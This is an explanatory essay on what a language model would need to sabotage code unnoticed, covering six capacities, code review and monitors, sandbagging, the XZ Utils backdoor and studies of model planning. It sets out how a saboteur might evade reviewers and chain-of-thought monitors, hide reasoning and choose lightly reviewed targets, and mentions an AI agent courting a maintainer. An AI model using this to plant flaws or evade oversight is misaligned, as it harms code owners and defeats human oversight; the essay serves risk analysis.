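# What a Language Model Would Need to Sabotage Code Without Being Noticed

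## What subtle code sabotage asks of a model

Code sabotage is deliberately writing code that harms its owner while appearing to do the assigned job. In its subtle form, the software works as asked and passes inspection despite the planted flaw. That flaw is often a backdoor, a hidden weakness that lets someone gain access or cause an effect that the owner did not intend. People have sabotaged each other's software for decades. Sabotage by language models, the systems behind products such as Claude and ChatGPT, is now a concern too, because they write much of the code at the companies that build them.

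Definitions of sabotage vary, even within one company. The February *Risk Report* (2026) from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, counted any case in which a model uses powerful access to "autonomously exploit, manipulate, or tamper with" an organisation's systems or decisions and so raises the risk of a later catastrophe, even if the model does the harm inadvertently. Two months later, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covers the model Claude Mythos Preview, excluded honest mistakes and intentional misuse from the threat. The narrower definition is the useful one here because a model needs no special ability to make a mistake.

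A sabotaged line of code can be identical to an honest bug. The two differ in how they came to be written, which a reviewer cannot determine from the line alone.

In misuse, a person decides to plant the flaw and tells the model to write it, so the person has already chosen the goal, the target and probably the moment. Many sabotage tests work in roughly the same way. Evaluators give the model a side task, which is a harmful second task to complete secretly during ordinary work. Such a test can show what a model is able to do, but it gives little evidence of what the model would do unasked.

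A cued model is one that someone has trained to behave differently when a particular cue appears. Papers often call it a backdoored model, which can be confusing because the backdoor is in the model rather than in the software it writes. A cued model may produce sabotaged code without working out when or why to do so, because its trainers decided both.

### How a change gets in, and who writes it

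A company's software is kept in a shared codebase. To change it, a programmer edits a separate copy and submits the differences as a pull request, usually with a short description of what the change does and why. Automated tests run on the pull request. Reviewers read it, ask questions, may send it back for revision, and eventually approve it. Someone then merges it, and the edit becomes part of the version that everybody else builds on. Code review is the inspection before the merge, whether a person or a program does it.

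A model acting as an agent, which runs commands and edits files by itself, can do all of this in the programmer's place. Whoever deploys it may add a monitor, a second model that reads the agent's actions, and sometimes its reasoning, and scores how suspicious they are. Some monitors review the actions only afterward, when the change may already be in use.

At the laboratories that give a figure, models now write most of the code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* put Claude's share of the company's merged code at more than 80% as of May 2026. Before the coding agent Claude Code came out as a preview in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The 80% figure counts lines merged into production that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. The company considers it conservative because the attribution has gaps and some of the remaining lines were not typed by humans either. Its leaders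 have also said 90% or more, but that estimate includes scripts and experimental code.

An earlier claim of 90%, by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, caused similar confusion. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, estimated that only a minority of teams had reached that level and that the company-wide average was more like 50% of merged lines.

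AI generated 75% of Google's new code in April 2026, up from 25% in 2024, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026). Human developers review that code, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Google may not update the figure often. Fraga (2026), in *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz sentido*, reported in October that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, thinks the percentage is no longer relevant and that the company now tracks productivity and quality.

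The evidence for OpenAI covers how widely its staff use coding agents, not what share of the code the agents write. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly all OpenAI staff use the company's agent Codex. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) described the company's researchers using coding agents throughout the day, often in several sessions at once. Individual engineers make stronger claims. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's Claude Code, had written no code for more than two months.

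A model at these companies would therefore have no trouble getting access to important code. To get a bad change into the codebase, it would have to get past review and monitoring, and how hard that is depends partly on how the model reasons.

### Forward passes and the chain of thought

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token takes one run of the network, called a forward pass. The network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many sequential steps of computation the model can do before it produces the token.

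Suppose a model is asked to multiply 17 by 24, subtract 9, and divide by 3. If it must reply with only the answer, it has to reach 133 without writing down any steps. If it can write first, it can put down 408, then 399, then 133, and each number becomes input for later passes, so no single pass has to do the whole calculation. This written working is called the chain of thought, and current models produce it before they act and between actions. A large model might well do this calculation without it, but calculations with more steps are harder, and researchers have started to measure how many steps models can manage without writing them down.

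Anyone reading the chain of thought can see the 408 and the 399, and would also see a plan to plant a flaw if the model wrote one there. Any steps the model doesn't write down have to happen as opaque reasoning, which is computation that affects the output but does not appear in the text.

Anthropic still has little confidence that any leading model gives a complete and accurate account of its reasoning, and it points to studies that found models leaving out unflattering information. The company relies on a weaker claim. If a model keeps a subject out of its written reasoning, it probably also loses the benefit of working through it in writing, which limits how sophisticated the hidden reasoning can be.

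### Six capacities

Six capacities seem to matter for sabotaging code unnoticed. This list comes from reasoning about the task rather than from an experiment, and a saboteur could do without each of them in some circumstances.

The most obvious requirement is technical skill. The model has to do the assigned work well enough that nobody rejects it, and understand the surrounding system well enough to predict what a flaw will do once the software runs. It would need less skill if the aim were vague, such as making a project go slightly worse. It would not have to write a flaw at all if it found someone else's accidental bug and didn't report it. Skill may no longer be the main limit. Anthropic believes that Mythos Preview may be capable of every task in the six routes to harm that it studied, including planting backdoors, if it had enough computing time, no monitoring and the chance to fail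 and try again. A model attempting real sabotage would usually be monitored and have no chance to retry.

Lookahead means choosing an early step because of what it will make possible later. Subtle sabotage seems to require it because software grows by small changes, and a harmful effect might depend on several of them, some not yet written. A saboteur would then have to write early edits to fit later ones. A model needs very little lookahead if the whole flaw fits inside one change to existing code, or if someone else has done the planning, as with a human instruction or a trained cue.

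Subtle sabotage also requires the capacity for consistency. The change's description, tests, code comments and documentation, and the model's answers to the reviewer, must agree with one another and with the code across every file the change touches, without revealing the change's real purpose. This is hardest in long projects, because the model has to maintain a false account over many exchanges. A short change that prompts no questions requires little consistency. So does a flaw that would pass for an ordinary mistake, because the model can then tell the truth about everything else.

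By reasoning about reviewers, a model can predict which parts of its work will draw attention. Human programmers often do this for innocent reasons, such as when they split a large change into pieces that a colleague can follow. A saboteur would need to do it more precisely, with some idea of what the particular reviewer knows and tends to check. This reasoning is unnecessary when nobody looks closely at the code. It might also matter less when the reviewer is a copy of the writer, since the model could use its own sense of what looks normal as a rough guide. That last point is a conjecture, but the situation does arise, since Anthropic uses Claude to review code that Claude wrote.

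The fifth capacity is doing all of this without revealing it, which involves two easily confused abilities. Opaque reasoning is working something out without writing down the steps. Secret keeping is carrying out a task without mentioning it, even in the chain of thought. Anthropic's example of secret keeping is a model that receives a code and must never reveal it, which takes hardly any reasoning but a lot of control over what the model writes. Anthropic counts both abilities among covert capabilities, which a model would need to undermine oversight on purpose without anyone noticing. The first claim in the August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.

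A model can plan openly in its chain of thought if nobody reads it. It also has less need to hide its reasoning if the sabotage takes little thought. METR (2025), an independent evaluator, raised this second point as its main disagreement when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report. It argued that Claude Opus 4 could in theory do significant "instinctual" misaligned reasoning without Anthropic's tests making it obvious, though it considered this unlikely. The objection is still a good one, because the argument from written reasoning covers only work that benefits from being written out.

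Finally, the model has to choose when to act. An agent may make thousands of changes, and few of them will be both worth sabotaging and lightly reviewed. A saboteur has to recognise those few and leave the rest alone, because a clumsy attempt on an unimportant file could prompt an investigation and end its chances everywhere else. The model doesn't have to choose when somebody else does it, as evaluators do when they assign a side task. The choice also matters less if getting caught has no consequences.

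### The reviewer sets the difficulty

How much of each capacity a model needs depends on who is checking and what they can see. To get past a reviewer who sees only the edited lines and the description, the model needs technical skill and a believable account of one change. If the reviewer also sees the project's history and the model's earlier contributions, consistency over time matters too. A monitor that reads the full record of the agent's actions sees the files it opened and the commands it tried, so the preparation also has to look innocent. If the monitor reads the chain of thought as well, the model also needs the fifth capacity.

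Anthropic built this dependence into its February threat model. It considered serious harm very unlikely if models could not reliably do complex technical work and people heavily reviewed and reworked their output. It considered such harm highly plausible if models routinely handled significant technical work with very little human oversight, as senior staff do, though the exact likelihood would depend on the models' goals and on the monitoring.

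Reviewers' time is under pressure. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that human review had become a bottleneck. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) has the best data from ordinary companies. It compared software companies that adopted AI coding tools at different times, using records of 300 million work events across 718 firms. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Reviewers were evidently still finding things to object to, but the data don't show how carefully they read each line. Reviews could have taken longer because changes waited in a queue, because reviewers read more closely, or both.

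Claude now does some of the code review at Anthropic, checking proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they can merge. In a retrospective analysis of incidents on its chat service, claude.ai, Anthropic found that reviewing every change this way would have stopped about a third of the bugs responsible. That is a real gain for code written by very good engineers, but about two thirds of the bugs would still have got through, and presumably nobody had tried to hide them. The analysis did not test deliberate concealment, so the catch rate for sabotage could be quite different.

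### Being able, being willing, and succeeding more than once

A model does harm only if it attempts a harmful act and the attempt works. Anthropic separately estimates how likely a model is to try, which is its propensity, and whether it could succeed, which is its capability. Subtle sabotage therefore won't come from a model that has every capacity on the list but no inclination to use them, or from a hostile model that gives itself away at the first attempt.

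A model's ability to sabotage code and its propensity to do so are harder to separate in testing than in theory. If a model never sabotages anything during an evaluation, it may be unwilling, unable, or able but holding back. Deliberately performing below one's ability on a test is called sandbagging, and a model good at concealment would presumably be good at sandbagging too. So evidence about covert capabilities also affects how far anyone can trust evidence about propensity.

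Success rates also need careful reading, because a model that can succeed once may not succeed reliably. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of going unnoticed, reviewers catch all the others, and attempts are independent. In fifty attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%, but reviewers would catch the model 47 or 48 times on average. If the first detection leads to an investigation, the relevant figure is the 5%. Reliability matters even more if a plan has ten steps that must all pass. With a 90% chance of passing each step, the whole plan works only about 35% of the time. These numbers are only illustrative, since real attempts by one model against one monitor would not be independent.

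Anthropic (2025) made much the same distinction in its pilot risk report on Claude Opus 4. It found strong reassurance against harms that would require extended, highly reliable work and evasion of detection, and less reassurance against others. Newer models have shifted that boundary somewhat. In February 2026, Anthropic described Claude Opus 4.6 as highly capable but not fully reliable at many tasks that would take a human specialist hours. By April, it was describing Mythos Preview the same way for tasks that would take hours or days.

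A backdoor is hard to class as a harm that needs a single success. Only one bad change has to get through review, but the flaw then has to stay hidden from everyone who later reads, tests or runs the code, for as long as the backdoor is meant to be useful.

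## The XZ Utils backdoor and what it took from its human author

XZ Utils is a free compression tool that comes with nearly every version of Linux. In March 2024 an engineer found a backdoor in it, planted by someone using the name Jia Tan. The project's developers worked in public, so anyone can still read the emails and code changes that led up to the attack. They give a rough human standard for what a model would have to do.

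### Two years of ordinary work

XZ Utils is open source, so anyone can read the code and propose changes. A maintainer decides which changes to accept. Lasse Collin had done that job, unpaid, since 2009. Cox (2024), in *Timeline of the xz open source attack*, dates Jia Tan's first contribution to 29 October 2021. It was a small configuration file, and the changes Jia Tan proposed next look harmless even in retrospect.

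In April 2022 an account named Jigar Kumar began complaining that one of Jia Tan's patches was taking too long, although Collin had already accepted four others. In May a second account, Dennis Ens, asked whether a related version of the software still had a maintainer. Collin apologised for being slow and said Jia Tan might get a bigger role. The emails then became harsher. Kumar wrote that Collin had lost interest. Collin replied that he hadn't, but that long-term mental health issues, among other things, limited what he could do on an unpaid hobby project. Two weeks later Ens urged him to hand over part of the project because "the community desires more". By the end of June Collin was calling Jia Tan practically a co-maintainer.

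The email addresses behind these complaints appear nowhere else on the internet, and Cox thinks somebody probably invented both people to push Collin. Collin had raised the idea of giving Jia Tan a bigger role before the worst of the emails arrived, so the pressure may only have hurried a decision he was already inclined to make.

Jia Tan could merge changes directly by the end of 2022 and was building official releases by March 2023. Przymus and Durieux (2025), in *Wolves in the Repository*, examined the project's 1,020 commits (recorded changes to the code) and 307 mailing-list messages, and found that Jia Tan did more work on documentation and translation than on program code. Jia Tan also reviewed other people's code reasonably well, answered users' questions, announced releases and moved the project to the code-hosting site GitHub, which gave Jia Tan ownership of its account there. *Towards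 Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) attributes more than 500 patches across several projects to Jia Tan.

On 24 February 2024, Jia Tan released version 5.6.0, which contained the backdoor. On affected machines, the backdoor let whoever held a particular private key run commands without logging in. A repaired version, 5.6.1, followed on 9 March. Jia Tan and another obscure account, Hans Jansen, then pressed the groups that distribute Linux to adopt the new versions. Two of the largest, Debian and Fedora, had already put the altered software into their test versions.

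### The discovery

Andres Freund, who works on the PostgreSQL database at Microsoft, found the backdoor by accident while measuring small differences in database speed. He needed an otherwise idle machine, but the program that handles remote logins kept using processor time, even when it was only rejecting logins with wrong usernames. He traced the activity to the XZ library.

Freund said on The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *Behind the Scenes of the XZ vuln* (2024) that he noticed the processor use first and measured the login delay later, as a quick way to check whether the backdoor was active. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024), he reported that a failed login took about 0.3 seconds with the old library and 0.8 seconds with the altered one. On the podcast, he called it a myth that the delay was what caught his attention, a popular version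 of the story that Mastronardi (2026) also tells in *Half a Second*.

Andres Freund, who found the backdoor in March 2024, had already missed it once. In late February his automated database tests produced an odd memory warning. He looked into it, ran out of time and suppressed the warning, hoping the next version would fix the problem. He isn't sure he would have found the backdoor in March if he hadn't remembered that warning. He had also switched off a processor feature to get steadier measurements, which happened to make the backdoor's spikes in processor use last longer. He wrote in a comment under *A backdoor in xz* (2024) that the discovery "really required a lot of coincidences".

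Freund privately told Debian and other distributors about the backdoor on 28 March and published his report the next day. The US cybersecurity agency CISA issued an alert, *Reported Supply Chain Compromise Affecting XZ Utils Data Compression Library, CVE-2024-3094* (2024), advising people to return to an unaffected version and look for signs of malicious activity. Red Hat, the company behind Fedora, told users to stop using Fedora's development version immediately. Its commercial product was not affected, according to Red Hat's *CVE-2024-3094* page. As far as Przymus and Durieux know, nobody used the backdoor.

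### What "passing review" meant here

By the time Freund noticed anything, the project had released the code and two major distributors had accepted it, much of this without independent review. O'Reilly's *Attacking Supply Chains at the Source* points out that most attacks of this kind slip bad code past a maintainer, whereas this one installed a corrupt maintainer. Collin confirmed in *xz backdoor*, a statement on Tukaani's website, that Jia Tan had created and signed the altered releases.

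Collin's involvement didn't guarantee safety either. He is listed as the committer of a late February change that disabled a security feature. Cox thinks he probably overlooked the problem, though Jia Tan could have forged the entry. Collin later reviewed the history and found no sign of forgery, which supports Cox's guess. Many accidental flaws get through review elsewhere, so it would be unfair to make much of one oversight by a volunteer.

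This attack would have counted as a success in a test that ended when the reviewer approved the change, but it lasted just under five weeks after release. The altered library was producing memory errors within days, and Jia Tan had to repair it in public while giving innocent reasons for the repairs. The people who ran into these symptoms were running XZ Utils or testing something else that depended on it, rather than reviewing its code.

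Technical skill therefore matters after review as well as before, because the code has to behave normally on machines its author has never seen. But symptoms are not a reliable safeguard, because a backdoor may not produce any. Freund had something to investigate only because this one did noticeable extra work at each login.

### Did trust matter more than clever code?

Much of the record suggests that Jia Tan succeeded by being patient and likeable, and that the programming was secondary. Only eight commits to XZ Utils contained malicious code, all of them from 2024, after two years of decent work. After the attack, Collin reviewed Jia Tan's work commit by commit and published his notes on the Tukaani site. He judged nearly all of it to be fine, though some was mediocre. He had to fix a memory leak, found some code more complicated than it needed to be, and had accepted a few additions he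 considered useless because Jia Tan kept insisting.

A similar attempt on the OpenJS Foundation failed. *Open Source Security (OpenSSF) and OpenJS Foundations Issue Alert for Social Engineering* (Ginn and Arasaratnam, 2024) describes emails asking the foundation to make the sender a maintainer of a popular JavaScript project. The sender had done little previous work on the project, and the foundation gave them no access. This was roughly the XZ approach without the two years of contributions. Another difference was that OpenJS had security policies and a council to consider the request, while Collin was mostly on his own.

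The case that the attack depended on clever code is stronger than popular accounts suggest. Arasaratnam, who runs the Open Source Security Foundation, called the attack "incredibly sophisticated" in The Star's *Why a near-miss cyberattack put US officials and the tech industry on edge* (2024). Thomas Roccia, a security researcher at Microsoft, said on a podcast that most malware researchers probably wouldn't have worked out what was going on. Freund, who found the backdoor, had given up in February because the code was too hard to follow in the time he had, which gave the attacker another month. The attack eventually failed because of its code, before anyone had caught Jia Tan in a lie.

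Jia Tan got the backdoor in by earning trust, and technical skill determined how long it lasted. Trust probably mattered more, because it left the code largely unreviewed, and the attacker would otherwise have needed much better code. Trust isn't one of the six capacities, but Jia Tan earned it mainly through consistency and reasoning about reviewers.

The persona didn't have to be perfectly consistent. Cox found one commit under a different email address and another under a longer name, "Jia Cheong Tan", but real contributors are inconsistent too, and neither slip seems to have worried anybody. Collin had mundane explanations for the odd time zones that people noticed in the commit records after the discovery. One supposedly suspicious commit carried his name because he had written much of it.

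The attacker's reasoning about reviewers shows most clearly in the choice of target, an important project with one overstretched maintainer. Nearly half of critical open-source software still depends on one or two maintainers, according to *Modern software is built on the backs of low-paid maintainers* (Ferreira, 2026).

The evidence that Jia Tan planned far ahead is weaker than the length of the operation suggests. Jia Tan may have planned everything from the first patch, or may have gained a useful position and decided later what to do with it. The best evidence of technical planning is that the Hans Jansen account submitted a speed improvement in June 2023, eight months before the attack, and the backdoor later depended on it. Przymus and Durieux say it remains unclear whether this was groundwork or a genuine contribution. Jansen returned in March 2024 to promote the backdoored version,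 which makes groundwork seem more likely.

The timing was good in one respect, because the releases came during a busy period shortly before distributors were due to publish major new versions. But developers of another Linux component were about to remove the link through which the backdoor reached the login program. Freund suspects that the attacker saw this coming and rushed, and that a less hurried version might have run fast enough to escape his notice. The formal proposal to remove the link came five days after the first altered release, so his theory requires that the attacker had already seen the idea mentioned in January, which is quite possible for someone following the component closely.

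Keeping the plan secret was the easiest part for a human. Jia Tan needed a false identity with no history, but could think about the attack, keep private notes or discuss it with accomplices without Collin seeing any of it.

### How far one case can be trusted

Nobody has identified Jia Tan. The Star reported suspicions that a powerful intelligence service was behind the attack. If so, the name may have belonged to a team, with the six capacities spread over several specialists. In that case, comparing a single model with "the human author" would require more of the model than of any one person on the team.

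Przymus and Durieux had no access to the private conversations in which Collin and Jia Tan did much of their work together. They also acknowledge that hindsight can make an ordinary act look calculated. Collin has promised his own account of how the backdoor got in, but he had not finished it when he last updated his statement.

A bigger problem is that researchers can study only the backdoors somebody found. Roccia asked how many others had gone undetected. Those attacks might have taken more skill than this one, or they might equally have taken far less effort, such as a single small change to a neglected project with no false identity to maintain. The XZ Utils case therefore shows what one ambitious attack required, but it is weak evidence of the minimum an attacker would need. Freund was more hopeful. He guessed that only about ten projects offered access to so many machines through the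 same login program, and he noted that people had caught other attempts at an earlier stage.

### What changes for a model

A coding model inside a company already has access to the code and a steady supply of legitimate work, so it can skip the part of the operation that took Jia Tan the most effort. But it normally lacks the authority to approve and publish its own changes, and the XZ attack depended on that authority.

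Remembering the plan and keeping it private were the easiest parts of the work for Jia Tan but could be the hardest for a model. Jia Tan kept up one identity for about two years and five months. A model may begin each session with no memory of earlier ones, so to follow a plan over months it would have to leave itself notes, which other people could read, or work out the plan again each time from the state of the project. People may also be able to inspect its thinking, which nobody could do with Jia Tan's.

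A model can work on many projects at once. Przymus and Durieux suspect that Jia Tan already used automatic translation, because the contributions covered so many languages, and they expect language models to make this kind of credibility easier to build. They propose crediting automated contributions to the tool, so that the person submitting them doesn't gain trust from them. In the July 2026 incident at the UK AI Security Institute, an AI agent itself tried to win over a maintainer, so the concern is no longer only about people using models.

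A model that works across many projects also has more to lose if it is caught. After the XZ backdoor was discovered, Collin had to check nearly three years of Jia Tan's commits. A company that caught its main coding model planting a backdoor would have reason to doubt everything the model had written, which at Anthropic would be most of the recently merged code. Whoever was behind Jia Tan could start again under another name, but suspicion of one copy of a model would extend to every copy.

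## Claude 3.5 Haiku choosing a rhyme in advance

Jia Tan may have prepared for the XZ backdoor eight months before planting it. It is less obvious that a language model can plan ahead without writing the plan down, since it is trained to predict the next token and might just pick each word to suit the ones before it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic found that at least one model sometimes plans ahead. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from October 2024, and found that it represented a rhyme word before it had written any of the line that ends in that word.

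This early result comes from an old model and a very small task, but it was among the first evidence that a commercial language model's forward passes contain lookahead that affects what the model writes.

### Finding the rhyme inside the model

The prompt asked for a rhyming couplet and gave the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A model could produce that line by writing something plausible about hunger and choosing a rhyme only near the end, and the researchers expected to find that Haiku did this.

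The researchers couldn't read this directly from Haiku's neurons, because a single neuron tends to respond to many unrelated things. So they trained a second network to imitate much of Haiku's internal computation using 30 million more readable units, called features. Most features are inactive on any given text, and each tends to respond to one recognisable thing, such as a word or a sound. They labelled a feature by looking at passages that activated it.

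They then traced how the features influenced one another, working backward from the word "rabbit" at the end of the couplet to find which features had pushed the model toward it and which earlier features had activated those. They discarded the weak connections and grouped similar features by hand. The result is called an attribution graph.

The graph showed that at the line break after "grab it", before Haiku wrote the first word of the second line, features for the sound of "grab it" had activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features also contributed to the word "like" in the middle of the line, through features for comparisons. Haiku seems to have been planning to end the line with "rabbit", and a comparison was a convenient way to do so.

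An attribution graph describes the imitation network, which doesn't reproduce Haiku perfectly, so the researchers' last step was to intervene in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, Haiku wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead, dropping the comparison as well as the rabbit. They could also insert an unrelated word. After a first line about grey clouds and falling rain, inserting "green" produced "And all the world is wet and green", which makes sense but doesn't rhyme. In the carrot couplet, interventions of this kind had an effect only at the line break.

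In a random sample of 25 poems, Haiku ended the line with the inserted word 70% of the time. That figure measures how often an inserted target worked, not how often Haiku picks one by itself. A better indication of how often it does so is that the researchers found features for a planned word in about half the poems they examined. In the other half, Haiku may not have planned, or the imitation network may have lacked the right features. Across all the prompts they tried, the method gave the researchers satisfying insight on about a quarter, and they published the successes. Although the study is good evidence that this kind of planning exists, it can't reliably show how common it is.

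### The same test on other models

Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the experiment on Haiku, since the company doesn't release the network. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) raised this objection in *What's the Plan?* and pointed out that the original evidence consisted of a small number of persuasive examples. They used a simpler method on 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). To turn a rhyme with "sick" into a rhyme with "pain", they averaged the model's internal state at the end of lines rhyming with each word, then added the difference between the two averages to the model's internal state as it read a new first line.

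This changed the rhyme in every model Maar and colleagues tested, although less reliably in the models that were worst at rhyming. It also changed some of the words leading up to the rhyme. A similar intervention on questions changed whether a model wrote "a" or "an" before the noun. Maar and colleagues concluded that implicit planning is universal.

Other results suggest that "universal" is too strong, or at least that it is true only if very modest planning counts. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, replaced a model's internal state at the line break with its state from a poem that had a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, this switched the rhyme up to 63% of the time. It had almost no effect in any other model they tested, including Qwen3 models up to 32 billion parameters and Llama-3 models up to 70 billion. Those models kept looking back at the last word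 of the first line, so they could rhyme without choosing a word in advance.

A probe, which is a small classifier trained to read information from a model's internal state, could nevertheless detect the rhyme at the line break in the larger Qwen and Llama models, but the models apparently weren't using that information. This matters beyond poetry because many claims about planning rest on probes alone. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives a simple example of the problem. When a model prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could probably read several of the coming numbers from its internal state because the sequence is so predictable, but the task needs no planning.

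Their own definition therefore has two parts. An internal representation must cause a particular word to appear later, which they call forward planning. It must also cause the model to write something beforehand that allows the word to follow, which they call backward planning. In their easiest test, models completed "Someone who handles financial records is". A model that is planning to write "accountant" should write "an" next. The smallest Qwen-3 models always wrote "a", the mid-sized ones did better, and only the 14-billion-parameter model was consistently good at it.

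Couplets were harder. Hanna and Ameisen could change which rhyme the larger Qwen-3 models produced, but the rest of the line didn't suit the new rhyme any better than the original line had. This conflicts somewhat with Maar and colleagues' results across 23 models, possibly because the tests differ. Maar and colleagues removed the first line and asked the model to fill in the missing last word, which would detect even a slight bias toward the rhyme. Most plausibly, small models are slightly biased toward an upcoming word, but choosing a word several tokens early and building the line around it is much less common.

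Claude Opus 4.6, a much newer model, does something like what Haiku did. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) repeated the carrot couplet on it in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They trained one copy of the model to describe an internal state in English, and another to turn a description back into an internal state. The description of Opus 4.6's state at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse, converted the edited description back, and used the difference to adjust Opus 4.6, which then wrote of "a ferocious mouse". This worked about half the time, and some of the results were odd. The descriptions can also include false details, so the changed line is better evidence of planning than the description.

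### How far ahead models plan

A couplet's second line is only about eight tokens long. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied longer stretches in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, asking how much of a chain of thought is already settled when it begins. They trained probes on the internal state at each token to predict the next eight tokens, the total length of the reasoning and the final answer. They used 12 tasks, ranging from general-knowledge questions to mathematics and logic puzzles. They tested Qwen3-32B and a smaller Qwen2.5-7B that they had trained on these tasks to give a rough upper bound on how much planning to expect.

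They described the models' horizon as "myopic". The clearest case was a task called Parity, in which the model counts how often a digit appears in a list and reports whether the total is odd or even. A probe predicted the smaller model's final answer with 51% accuracy, about chance, after the model had counted the second-last digit, and with 97% accuracy after the last. Qwen3-32B gave almost the same result. The whole list was in the prompt, so in principle either model could have worked out the answer much earlier.

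On questions that depend mostly on knowledge, the probes could often detect the likely answer within the first few tokens. This early guess was probably a first impression rather than a plan, because it was less accurate than the answer the model gave when asked to reply without reasoning. When the probes predicted upcoming tokens, the correct token was among their top five guesses more than half the time only for the next two tokens, even in the model trained for the tasks. The probes were also poor at predicting how long the reasoning would be, except where its length followed the length of the input.

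A failed probe doesn't prove that a plan is absent, because the information might be stored in a form the probe can't read. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, avoided that problem by testing what models could do. They gave a model a list of connections that formed several equally long paths out from a central point, and asked it to name the first stop on the path to a given destination. Since the paths looked alike near the centre, the model had to trace the route internally before answering, and longer paths took more steps.

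A tiny network trained from scratch learned to do this for routes needing three steps of lookahead. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five after training on the task. GPT-5.4, which the researchers could not train, reached seven with its written reasoning switched off and worked examples in the prompt. These figures count any performance detectably better than guessing, which is a low bar. When models could write the route out, they solved twenty-step problems, the longest tried, after only 20 rounds of training updates.

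The limit depends on how these networks are trained. Models trained on five-step routes could then solve some eight-step ones, although training directly on eight-step routes had failed. The paper also cites earlier work in which small networks managed at least 15 steps after training on a mixture of easy and hard cases. So the main difficulty seems to be discovering a long internal procedure when training rewards only the right final answer. Someone who deliberately taught a model the procedure might raise the limit considerably.

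Eight tokens of verse, two tokens of reasoning and seven steps along a path are different quantities that can't easily be converted into one another. The studies also mostly used models well behind the best of late 2026. Planning tended to improve with model size, but going from a network with 1.6 million parameters to GPT-5.4 added only four steps.

### Planning ahead in code

Code seems a better place than poetry to look for planning, because an early line often has to fit a later one. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) studied the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma-2-2B on 60 short Python exercises it could already solve. They counted the model as planning only if a feature pointed to a token the model hadn't written yet, and if suppressing that feature removed the later token and changed both the next token and something between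 the two.

In one exercise, the model had to sort a list of pairs by their second item. It began the sort command and wrote a comma, which is useful only if more instructions follow. Features for the number 1, which selects the second item, were already active eight tokens before the model wrote the number. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its tests.

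The method clearly classified 24 of the 60 exercises. The model planned in 13 and improvised in 11, and the researchers found no rule that separated the two groups. The same model improvised on the carrot couplet, ending its line with "a crunchy habit". The version of Gemma without instruction training solved all 11 improvised exercises but only seven of the 13 planned ones, so weaker models may go wrong in planning. Thirteen exercises is a small sample, though, and each program was only a few lines long.

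Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026), in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, report predicting much further ahead. They ran two open models as agents on 1,231 real programming tasks, collecting 22,714 runs with a median of 52 steps. In each step, the agent writes something and gets a result back, so a step is far longer than a token. They trained probes to predict whether the program would pass its tests at the current step or some number of steps later.

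They scored the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The best score for the current program was 0.83. For the program 25 steps later, probes on one of the models scored about 0.55 on the first set of tasks and 0.65 on the second. They call this reach the agent's "latent programming horizon" and put it at roughly 25 steps.

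That probably overstates how much the agents were planning. The median run included only two edits, so the program may often have been unchanged 25 steps later. An easy task is also likely to end well whatever the agent plans, and a probe could learn to recognise easy tasks. The scores fit this explanation, because they stopped falling after about 25 steps and stayed slightly above chance even at 50. Silva and colleagues acknowledge that their probes don't show that the agents use the information, and leave that test to future work.

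There is therefore good evidence that models choose code several tokens before writing it, but only weak evidence that they do so further ahead. That range would be enough for some short flaws, but is far too short for a plan spread over several changes. These studies also looked at ordinary programs and didn't test whether a model could plan ahead while concealing its aim, which might be harder.

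### Why revising makes lookahead less important

The plans discussed so far had to exist inside the network, mostly while it produced a few tokens. A model that writes a chain of thought can put its plan into words, so it needs only enough internal lookahead to write the plan's next sentence. Models that could trace only five or seven steps internally might follow a route of twenty this way. Writing the plan down also gets around the limit on how much computation a model can do per token.

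An agent that can draft and revise files doesn't need a complete plan. It can write a rough version, run the tests, see what breaks and revise the code.

Suppose a program depends on ten design choices, and a model has a 90% chance of getting each one right. If it has to write the whole program once, without running anything, it will get all ten right only about 35% of the time. If tests then expose every wrong choice and the model gets one more try at each, again with a 90% chance, each choice ends up right 99% of the time. The whole program is then right about 90% of the time, even though the model is no better at looking ahead. Real choices affect one another and real tests miss some errors, so the gain would usually be smaller, but this helps explain how models that plan only a short way ahead internally can complete long software tasks.

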